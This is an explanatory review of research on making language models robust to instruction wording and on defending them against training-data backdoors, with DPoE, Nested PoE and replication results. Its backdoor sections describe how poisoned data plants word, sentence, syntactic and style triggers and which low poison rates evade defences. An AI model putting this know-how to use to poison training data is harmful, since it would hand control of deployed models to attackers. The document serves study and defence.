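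The printed maximum is probably a mistake, because the experiments fit a minimum. At $\lambda = 1$, a minimum would shrink the term in this example to 0.018, whereas a maximum would leave it at 0.5. Yan and colleagues' model with $\lambda = 1$ scored within 0.4 points of ordinary tuning on instructions with character, word and sentence changes, which suggests that the contrastive term had little effect. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis that retests CoIN, also caps the term at the size of the ordinary loss.

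### What the gains consist of

Yan and colleagues started from Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of the language model LLaMA. They trained it further on about 52,000 examples from 25 datasets in FLAN, a collection of existing datasets rewritten as instructions. For comparison, they trained another copy on the same data, including the paraphrases, but without the contrastive loss.

They tested the models with PromptBench, a benchmark that alters instructions in several ways, on ten datasets from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tasks. Each condition had six instructions per dataset, none of which appeared in training. The table's examples come from slides by Yan and colleagues, and its scores are average accuracies.

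| Instruction | Example | Alpaca | Further tuning | CoIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | "Review the sentence below…" | 52.0 | 69.2 | 71.1 |
| Character changes | "Reiew the seVntence below…" | 46.3 | 65.6 | 69.4 |
| Word changes | "Analyzed the assertion below…" | 45.0 | 63.1 | 67.5 |
| Sentence changes | "LGOZMPXsPd" added at the end | 50.4 | 65.8 | 68.8 |
| Paraphrase | "Evaluate the sentence below…" | 52.7 | 67.9 | 69.4 |

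CoIN scores higher than further tuning in every row, by 2.9 points on average (the abstract gives 2.5). But most of the improvement over Alpaca comes from further tuning, which accounts for 17.2 of the 19.1 points gained on clean instructions and at least 80% of the gain in every other row.

The gain from CoIN is smallest for paraphrases, at 1.5 points, although paraphrases were the only variation it trained on. Accuracy on clean instructions rose by 1.9 points, so the gap between clean and paraphrased instructions grew from 1.3 points to 1.7. The gap shrank from 3.6 points to 1.7 for character changes and from 6.1 to 3.6 for word changes. So CoIN made accuracy depend less on typos and odd word choices, but by this measure it did not reduce the effect of paraphrasing. One possible reason is that the comparison model trained on the same paraphrases and had already learned most of what it could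 from them.

The gains are also uneven across tasks. Accuracy rose by 6.3 points on judging grammar and 5.4 on identifying paraphrases, but by only 1.7 on natural language inference and 1.4 on sentiment. Three of the ten datasets test grammar or paraphrase identification, and they account for about 60% of the total gain.

Yan and colleagues also report that the standard deviation of accuracy fell in every condition, for instance from 11.7 to 9.8 points for character changes. Most of that spread comes from differences between datasets, such as 91.1% accuracy on a sentiment dataset and 58.7% on a question-answering one, rather than from wording. Within a single dataset, CoIN's accuracy varied by only about 3 points across the six instructions with character changes. The standard deviations by type of task are more informative. They fell from 9.2 to 3.9 for grammar and from 11.0 to 5.9 for paraphrase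 identification, but only from 3.7 to 3.5 for natural language inference.

All the test tasks had appeared in training, and only the instructions were new. Yan and colleagues chose this design to separate the effect of wording from the difficulty of an unfamiliar task. They therefore did not test whether CoIN helps when the task and the instruction are both new, which is the situation instruction tuning is meant for.

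### Two remedies from the same period

Sun, Shaib and Wallace compared outputs instead of hidden states. Their method puts a few trainable vectors, called a soft prompt, in front of the input and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. It trains these vectors with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{CE} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{KL},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the ordinary loss and $\mathcal{L}_{KL}$ measures how far the model's predicted word probabilities under a paraphrased instruction differ from those under the original.

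The method raised Alpaca's accuracy with unfamiliar instructions from 42.9 to 46.6 on part of BIG-bench, a varied set of tasks, and from 39.7 to 41.8 on MMLU, a test of expert knowledge. Training the soft prompt on the same paraphrases without the consistency term raised accuracy by at most 0.3 points. Training the whole model on them lowered its accuracy, whereas further tuning produced most of the improvement in Yan and colleagues' experiment. The results may differ because Yan and colleagues tested the model on the tasks they had trained it on, while Sun, Shaib and Wallace used separate benchmarks.

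In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models via Consistency Alignment*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2024) measured how consistent a model's complete answers are across paraphrases of the same question. Their consistency rate is the share of answer pairs that agree. If eight of ten answers agree with one another and the other two agree only with each other, 29 of the 45 pairs match, a rate of 0.64.

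The training has two stages. The model first learns from paraphrased instructions paired with the original answers. In the second stage, it answers the paraphrased instructions and grades each answer from 0 to 2, based on whether it is the right type of answer and whether it is correct. A ranking loss then makes better answers more probable than worse ones.

On 56 tasks kept out of training, the consistency rate of Vicuna-7B, another open model derived from LLaMA, rose as follows:

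| Training | Consistency rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.65 |
| Ordinary tuning | 0.71 |
| Tuning with paraphrases | 0.78 |
| Both stages | 0.83 |

GPT-4 also scored 0.83, though it had written the test paraphrases and judged which answers agreed, including its own. The 13-billion-parameter Vicuna improved less, from 0.80 to 0.84.

In the second stage, the model grades each of its answers separately, using the reference answer. Despite the method's name, it never compares the answers with one another. Consistency improves because correct answers to the same question tend to agree. This grading avoids rewarding a model for being consistently wrong, but it needs reference answers, which a pure test of invariance does not.

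### A retest on newer models

Sadrieh trained four models, two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen3, on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets of task types not seen in training. Ordinary training on several phrasings of each instruction matched or beat CoIN on every measure. For most models, it also did so on new examples from the training tasks, so unfamiliar tasks can't fully explain the result.

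The more likely cause is that CoIN takes the hidden state from the last token of the answer, when the model has processed both the instruction and the answer. The positive example always has the same answer as the original, and the hard negative always has a different one, so a model can reduce the contrastive loss by representing "yes" and "no" differently, without learning that two instructions mean the same thing.

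Sadrieh's measurements fit this account. Sadrieh calculated how much more similar two phrasings of the same example are than two different examples. After training with CoIN, this difference was large at the end of the answer. But at the end of the prompt, before the model answers, it was only 0.21 for the smaller Llama model and 0.08 for the smaller Qwen model.

Moving the contrastive loss to the end of the prompt raised both figures to 0.61, but accuracy, measured by overlap with the reference answer, fell by 0.4 points for the Llama model and 4.4 for the Qwen model. Answers varied across phrasings as much as before or slightly more. This is a problem for the idea behind CoIN as well as its implementation. Models that represent equivalent prompts alike tend to be more accurate, but training the two models to do so did not make them more accurate or more consistent.

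The retest also has limits. Sadrieh kept Yan and colleagues' values for $\tau$ and $\lambda$ instead of tuning them for the new models. The retest also used hand-written templates without typos, so it doesn't cover the character and word changes on which CoIN had gained most. On paraphrases, where CoIN had gained least, the two studies' results are fairly close.

Penalising differences between outputs, as Sun, Shaib and Wallace had done, was no more reliable. Sadrieh tested a related method called PPCL, which scored best on every measure for the larger Llama model, but for both Qwen models it did worse than training on a single phrasing. On the Llama models, PPCL made outputs agree on the training tasks, but this advantage disappeared on new tasks.

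Sadrieh also found that looking for the best instruction can't solve the problem. Suppose one phrasing works on half the examples and another on the other half. Both score 50%, so a comparison of averages shows no sensitivity, even though every answer depends on the wording. In Sadrieh's experiments, 54% of the variation within examples was of this kind, which no fixed ranking of phrasings could explain.

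Sadrieh's own remedy changes how the model learns from several phrasings at once. For 57% of the smaller Llama model's parameters, at least two phrasings of the same examples pushed the parameter's value in opposite directions. The remedy finds the dominant direction for each parameter and averages only the updates that agree with it. This roughly halved the variation within examples for the two small models. It gave no such advantage for the two 8-billion-parameter models, which Sadrieh trained with LoRA, a technique that updates only small added matrices.

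### How sensitive current models are

Some of the largest measured effects were in older models. Sadrieh cites a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat. In Sadrieh's own tests, the gap between the best and worst phrasings was still 34% to 57% of average performance, depending on the model. But those models have at most 8 billion parameters, and the larger ones varied much less across phrasings of the same example than the smaller ones.

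Recent results for larger models are mixed. *AlienBench* (2026), which measures how novel a model's ideas are, also tests models on five rewordings of its prompt. The most sensitive model, Mistral Large 4, averaged 5.16 with the original prompt and between 5.27 and 7.97 with the rewordings. One rewording was not a strict paraphrase, because it left out the instruction to imagine something.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested whether models put a living subject before an object when deciding what to do first. It controlled meaning more tightly, excluding any paraphrase that either of two judges rejected. Across 262 prompts, none of the four models showed a statistically reliable shift in how often it put the subject first, though individual decisions could have changed in both directions and cancelled out in the average. The two studies also measure very different things,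 so they don't show whether current models in general have become less sensitive to wording.

### The connection with safety

The later uses of contrastive training that Sadrieh reviews also aim at robustness to prompts. Aissi and colleagues used it in reinforcement learning, and Liu and colleagues applied it only to the layers most sensitive to wording. No safety defence appears to build on CoIN, so CoIN's link to Chen's safety work is thematic.

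An attacker can hide a backdoor trigger in an instruction, and a model whose answers didn't depend on wording would ignore it. CoIN's 3.0-point gain on PromptBench's random strings is hardly evidence of protection against backdoors. The strings look a little like triggers, but a trigger works because the model has been trained to associate it with an answer, and no one had trained the model to do that with these strings.

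## Defending against backdoors by removing shortcuts

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a model by tampering with its training data. The model works normally until an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. For example, a poisoned hate-speech filter might pass any post that contains a certain odd word. Ordinary accuracy tests miss this because their inputs don't contain the trigger, so researchers also measure the attack success rate (ASR), which is how often the model assigns the attacker's label to test inputs that contain the trigger.

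Some triggers are rare words or fixed sentences, which a defender may notice because they don't fit the surrounding text. Others are a sentence structure ("syntactic" triggers) or a writing style, which don't add any out-of-place words. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *From Shortcuts to Triggers*, tested an existing defence called ONION, which deletes words that look improbable in their context. On SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences, ONION cut the ASR of word triggers to 18.8% but left the ASR of syntactic triggers at 93.3%. Their own defence, DPoE (denoised product of experts), treats a backdoor as a shortcut that someone created on purpose, and doesn't look for triggers.

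### The argument for DPoE

DPoE rests on three premises:

1. A trigger is a spurious correlation between a feature of the input and a label.
2. A shallow model learns this correlation sooner than it learns the real task.
3. A main model trained on whatever the shallow model leaves unexplained will not learn the trigger.

The first premise holds almost by definition, since the attacker creates a link that exists only in the poisoned data. Other groups have built on this premise too. *SEEP* (2024) describes Z-defense, which looks for phrases with a suspiciously strong link to one label and removes every training example that contains them.

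As in ordinary debiasing, though, the shallow model may also absorb legitimate features, such as the word "dreadful" in a film review. Liu and colleagues justify the method by assuming that the shallow model predicts all labels equally on examples without a trigger, which is unlikely if it can recognise such words. To see whether this matters, they trained on clean data, which had no triggers. PoE stayed within 0.2 points of ordinary training on all three datasets, so losing simple legitimate features did little harm on these tasks.

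For the second premise, Liu and colleagues cite *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), which mentions an earlier study with the opposite result, in which networks were more accurate on clean examples early in training. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* attributes the difference to the earlier study covering only BadNets, a simple attack. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a comparison of many attacks and defences, found that the loss usually fell faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones, and the exceptions again involved BadNets. Evidently, a network does not always learn a trigger first just because it looks simple to a person.

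In *Backdoor Token Unlearning*, Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence for language models. They poisoned SST-2 with four kinds of trigger and measured how far training moved the embeddings of different tokens. In all four cases, tokens associated with the trigger moved further than others. With word triggers, the gap was about ten times larger when they trained only the embedding layer than when they trained the whole network. This suggests that a restricted model separates the trigger from the task more clearly, which is roughly what DPoE relies on.

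The premise is weakest when the attacker poisons few examples. In *BackdoorBench*, the speed advantage of poisoned examples shrank along with the poison rate, the share of training examples the attacker altered. Liu and colleagues used poison rates of 5% for word and sentence triggers, 20% for syntactic ones, and higher rates in further tests. Jiang and colleagues achieved an ASR above 90% with a rate of only 0.7%, and five of the six existing defences they tried left the ASR at 89% or more. The six did not include DPoE.

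### How the two models share the work

The shallow model, which Liu and colleagues call the trigger-only model, consists of the first few layers of a Transformer with a classifier on top. If it predicts the probabilities $b$ and the main model predicts $p$, training uses the combination

$$\hat{p} = \text{softmax}(\log p + \beta \cdot \log b).$$

With $\beta = 1$, this is the PoE that READ is based on. A larger $\beta$ gives the trigger-only model more influence. Suppose the main model gives each of two labels a probability of 0.5, and the trigger-only model gives the training label a probability of 0.9. With $\beta = 1$, the combined probability of the training label is 0.9 and the main model's training signal is 0.1. With $\beta = 2$, the combined probability is about 0.988 and the signal falls to 0.012.

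DPoE trains both models through this combined loss. If $z_y$ and $w_y$ are the main and trigger-only models' scores for the training label $y$, the derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_y} = \hat{p}_y - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_y} = \beta\,(\hat{p}_y - 1).$$

The two models therefore receive the same error signal, apart from the factor $\beta$. If they had the same architecture and $\beta$ were 1, nothing in the loss would determine which of them learned the trigger. The third premise thus depends on the second, because the trigger-only model has to learn the trigger before the main model does. Wang and colleagues did not train READ's biased model on the combined loss, so it keeps learning even from examples that the main model already classifies correctly.

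This difference may help explain why DPoE reduces accuracy so little. Once the main model has learned a legitimate feature, the trigger-only model is less likely to learn it. But if the main model learns a trigger first, the trigger-only model is also less likely to learn that, and the backdoor stays in the model that the defender keeps.

### False labels and no clean data

In ordinary debiasing, a shortcut example usually has the correct label, but the model relies on the shortcut to predict it. A poisoned example typically has a false label. If the attacker's label is "positive", a scathing review containing the trigger is labeled positive, and any signal the trigger-only model doesn't capture teaches the main model that scathing reviews are positive.

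Chen had worked on false labels before, in *Learning from Noisy Labels for Entity-Centric Information Extraction* (Zhou and Chen, 2021). The paper builds on the observation that models take longer to memorise false labels than true ones and forget them more often, because false labels contradict the rest of the data. Copies of a model that start from different random values therefore tend to disagree about mislabelled examples. Zhou and Chen trained two copies together and added a loss that pulls each copy's predictions towards the average of the two. On TACRED, where about 6.6% of labels are wrong, this raised BERT-base's F1 score from 68.9 to 71.1 on the original test set and from 76.9 to 80.0 on a corrected version.

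The trigger makes poisoned labels easy to learn, so two copies of a model would probably agree on them early, and a method that relies on disagreement would miss them. Graf, Liu and Chen (2024), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, tested a related approach called TERM, which trains models to resist outliers. On SST-2, sentence triggers still had an attack success rate of 98.6% under TERM. Denoising makes more sense as an addition to PoE, because once the trigger-only model has learned the trigger, the remaining false labels look more like ordinary noise.

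Liu and colleagues tried four ways of doing this:

- R-Drop runs each example through the main model twice, with different units randomly switched off, and penalises differences between the two predictions. This is close to Zhou and Chen's method, with two passes through one model instead of two models.
- Label smoothing replaces a label's certainty of 1 with a slightly lower value and spreads the rest over the other labels.
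- Symmetric cross-entropy adds a second loss that treats the model's own prediction as the truth and measures how far the given label departs from it.
- Re-weighting gives less weight to examples that the trigger-only model predicts with high confidence.

The defender also has to choose $\beta$ and other settings without clean data or examples of the trigger. Liu and colleagues build a substitute development set from the poisoned training data. An example goes into a "pseudo-poisoned" set if the trigger-only model gives its training label a probability close to 1 but the main model gives that label a probability below about 0.2. Examples with the opposite pattern go into a "pseudo-clean" set. A good main model's predictions should differ from the training labels in the pseudo-poisoned set and match them in the pseudo-clean set.

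The evaluation is circular if the defender tests each configuration on the examples its own models selected. On a task with two labels, a main model that gives the training label a probability below 0.2 predicts the other label, so the configuration's accuracy on the pseudo-poisoned set will be zero however many triggers it missed. Graf and colleagues point out a version of this problem in which the trigger-only model learns just one of several triggers, so the set contains only that trigger and the defence looks complete. They also count how many examples the two models select, since an unusually low count suggests that some triggers went undetected.

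### Results on poisoned data

The table shows ASR in percent for BERT-base on SST-2. The mixed attack uses word, sentence and syntactic triggers on different examples.

| Trigger | No defence | Trained on clean data | PoE alone | DPoE with R-Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 97.8 | 11.2 | 10.0 | 6.1 |
| Sentence | 99.8 | 21.9 | 18.2 | 12.6 |
| Syntactic | 95.8 | 25.2 | 29.1 | 23.0 |
| Mixed | 96.8 | 20.6 | 28.4 | 12.7 |

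Accuracy on clean test data with DPoE stayed within 0.9 points of the undefended model's.

ASR counts every triggered input that gets the attacker's label, whatever the reason, so the figures in the clean-data column are above zero. A model without a backdoor still misclassifies about 9% of ordinary SST-2 sentences. Inserting an unrelated sentence into a review or forcing the review into a fixed structure can also blur its meaning, which would explain the higher figures in those rows. So an ASR of 23.0% for syntactic triggers is about what one would expect from a model with no backdoor.

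Liu and colleagues take scores below this level as a sign of added robustness. Training could also have made the model less likely to predict the attacker's label for any input, which would lower the attack success rate without improving how well the model understands the text. Measuring accuracy separately for each label would help distinguish these explanations.

PoE alone accounts for most of the reduction in ASR. On SST-2, R-Drop helps most against mixed triggers, where it more than halves the remaining ASR. Denoising is mainly meant to protect accuracy, but R-Drop changes accuracy on SST-2 by less than a point in either direction. The benefit is clearer on the news-topic dataset AG News, where adding R-Drop to PoE raised accuracy under the word attack from 89.8% to 94.9%.

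None of the four denoising options was best in every case. Re-weighting reduced the ASR of syntactic triggers on SST-2 to 14.7%, compared with 23.0% for R-Drop, while label smoothing nearly eliminated the same attack on AG News. Denoising sometimes made results worse. For sentence triggers on SST-2, symmetric cross-entropy raised the ASR from 18.2% without denoising to 25.9%.

Liu and colleagues repeated the R-Drop version on Llama-2-7B, a much larger model. On SST-2, ASR started between 92% and 100% and fell to 7.3% for word triggers, 15.3% for sentence triggers, 19.5% for syntactic triggers and 16.3% for the mixture. Accuracy fell by 0.6 to 2.2 points. On OffensEval, a dataset of offensive tweets, ASR was below 9% for every attack, but accuracy fell by up to 3.5 points. The comparison doesn't include a Llama model trained on clean data, so it is harder to tell how much of the remaining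 ASR comes from the backdoor.

All these tests involve classification. Liu and colleagues expect that the method would have to be adapted substantially for text generation. DPoE also requires control of training, so it can't help someone who downloads a finished model or uses one through a service.

### Several triggers at once

A rare word is visible in a single token, whereas a style may only show across a whole sentence, and one small model may not capture both. Graf and colleagues' Nested PoE therefore uses four trigger-only models. A small additional network, the gate, decides for each example how much weight $g_j$ to give each model's prediction $b_j$, and the term $\log b$ in DPoE's formula becomes

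$$q = \sum_{j=1}^{4} g_j \log b_j.$$

Before the main training, the defender trains each small model to recognise one type of trigger by inserting triggers of their own choosing into a small clean dataset. The defender doesn't need to know the attacker's actual trigger but, unlike with DPoE, does need clean data and a guess at the likely types.

When three trigger types were mixed on SST-2, the attack success rate (ASR) was 26.0% with Nested PoE and 34.6% with DPoE. Adding a stylistic trigger raised these rates to 44.7% and 53.7%, so neither method stopped the attack. The difference between the methods was much larger on TREC, a question-classification dataset, where ASR with all four trigger types was 10.8% for Nested PoE and 85.2% for DPoE.

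The practice stage cut the attack success rate of syntactic triggers on TREC from 99.8% to 4.2%, but raised it on SST-2 from 12.9% to 40.0%. Graf and colleagues suggest that what a model learns from one trigger transfers unevenly to others of the same type. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can't tell in advance whether the stage will help or hurt.

### How well DPoE holds up in other tests

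For their comparison, Graf and colleagues implemented DPoE again. Jiang and colleagues, who have no connection with Chen's group, tested it as one of nine rivals to their own defence. The three papers report quite different ASRs for DPoE on SST-2:

| Trigger | Liu and colleagues | Graf and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 6.1 | 9.3 | 19.6 |
| Sentence | 12.6 | 12.5 | 50.5 |
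| Syntactic | 23.0 | 90.6 | 37.0 |
| Stylistic | not tested | 85.1 | 17.4 |
| Mixed (three types) | 12.7 | 34.6 | not tested |

The 90.6% for syntactic triggers is the most troubling figure. An undefended model scored 95.6%, so DPoE barely helped. Graf and colleagues used the same base model, poison rate and denoising method as the original paper, and two of them had worked on that paper. The most likely explanation is a difference in settings such as $\beta$ or the depth of the trigger-only model, which the substitute development set is supposed to help researchers choose well.

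Jiang and colleagues' results also vary by dataset. On AG News, DPoE held ASR to 1.6% for word triggers and 5.3% for sentence triggers, but 55.5% for syntactic triggers. CUBE, which groups training examples by their internal representations and discards suspicious clusters, reached 3.9% on syntactic triggers, with accuracy 3.4 points lower. On OLID, the dataset behind OffensEval, DPoE failed, with ASRs of 98.8% for word triggers and 95.5% for sentence triggers. Under three of the four attacks, accuracy fell to between 50% and 56%, from at least 76% without a defence. On a two-label task, this looks more like a collapsed training run than a trigger too hard to absorb. Liu and colleagues had reported about 84% accuracy and ASRs below 8% on OffensEval.

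*SoK* (2025), a review of 183 backdoor defences, found that most tests use simple, visible triggers, and recommends testing against attackers who adapt to the defence. DPoE's original tests covered a wider range of triggers, but none included an attacker who tried to exploit the trigger-only model's limits.

*GradSentry* (2026), a defence for fine-tuning large language models, leaves DPoE out of its comparison and treats GraCeFul, which clusters training examples by their gradients, as the state of the art. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) places DPoE among the methods that use shallow layers to absorb a backdoor, but argues that DPoE has an easier task because it defends pretrained models. These already have much of their legitimate knowledge before they see the poisoned data, whereas a model trained from scratch has to learn that knowledge and the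 backdoor together.

### Links between the robustness and safety work

DPoE is the clearest link between Chen's research on shortcuts and Chen's research on safety. Liu and colleagues cite READ as an example of the shortcut research that inspired them and as support for the idea that shallow models overfit to simple associations. READ doesn't quite fit the second point, since its biased model didn't have to be shallow. Fei Wang and Chen are authors of both papers, and the same National Science Foundation grant supported both.

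READ and DPoE both appeared as preprints in May 2023, although DPoE reached a conference only in 2024, so we can't infer that the group finished READ and then adapted it for security. Neither paper reports the other's tests, so it is unknown whether READ's attention residual would block a trigger or whether DPoE would improve accuracy on HANS. DPoE does draw on a 2021 paper by Zhou and Chen, which Liu and colleagues cite as evidence that consistent predictions help against false labels. In his research statement, Chen lists that paper under robustness, separately from DPoE.

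In *Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations*, Mo, Xu and colleagues (2025) proposed a defence for models that users can reach only through a service. It identifies the user's task, retrieves relevant worked examples from a pool of clean data and adds them to the prompt. They report that it outperformed existing defences in most of their settings, including against triggers hidden in instructions. Because the defence doesn't change the model, the backdoor remains, and the examples only counteract it for the current query. In this respect the method is closer to context-faithful prompting, which Chen cites in his statement as a test-time defence, than to DPoE.

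The group's recent guardrails, systems that check for unsafe content or actions, do not appear to draw on shortcut removal. *ThinkGuard* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trains a safety classifier on both labels and critiques written by a stronger model. *AGrail* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) generates and refines safety checks for AI agents as they work on different tasks. Neither abstract mentions spurious correlations or debiasing. ThinkGuard outperformed models trained on the labels alone. Wen, Zhou and colleagues attribute the gain to more deliberate reasoning, though critiques could conceivably also discourage a classifier from relying on superficial cues.
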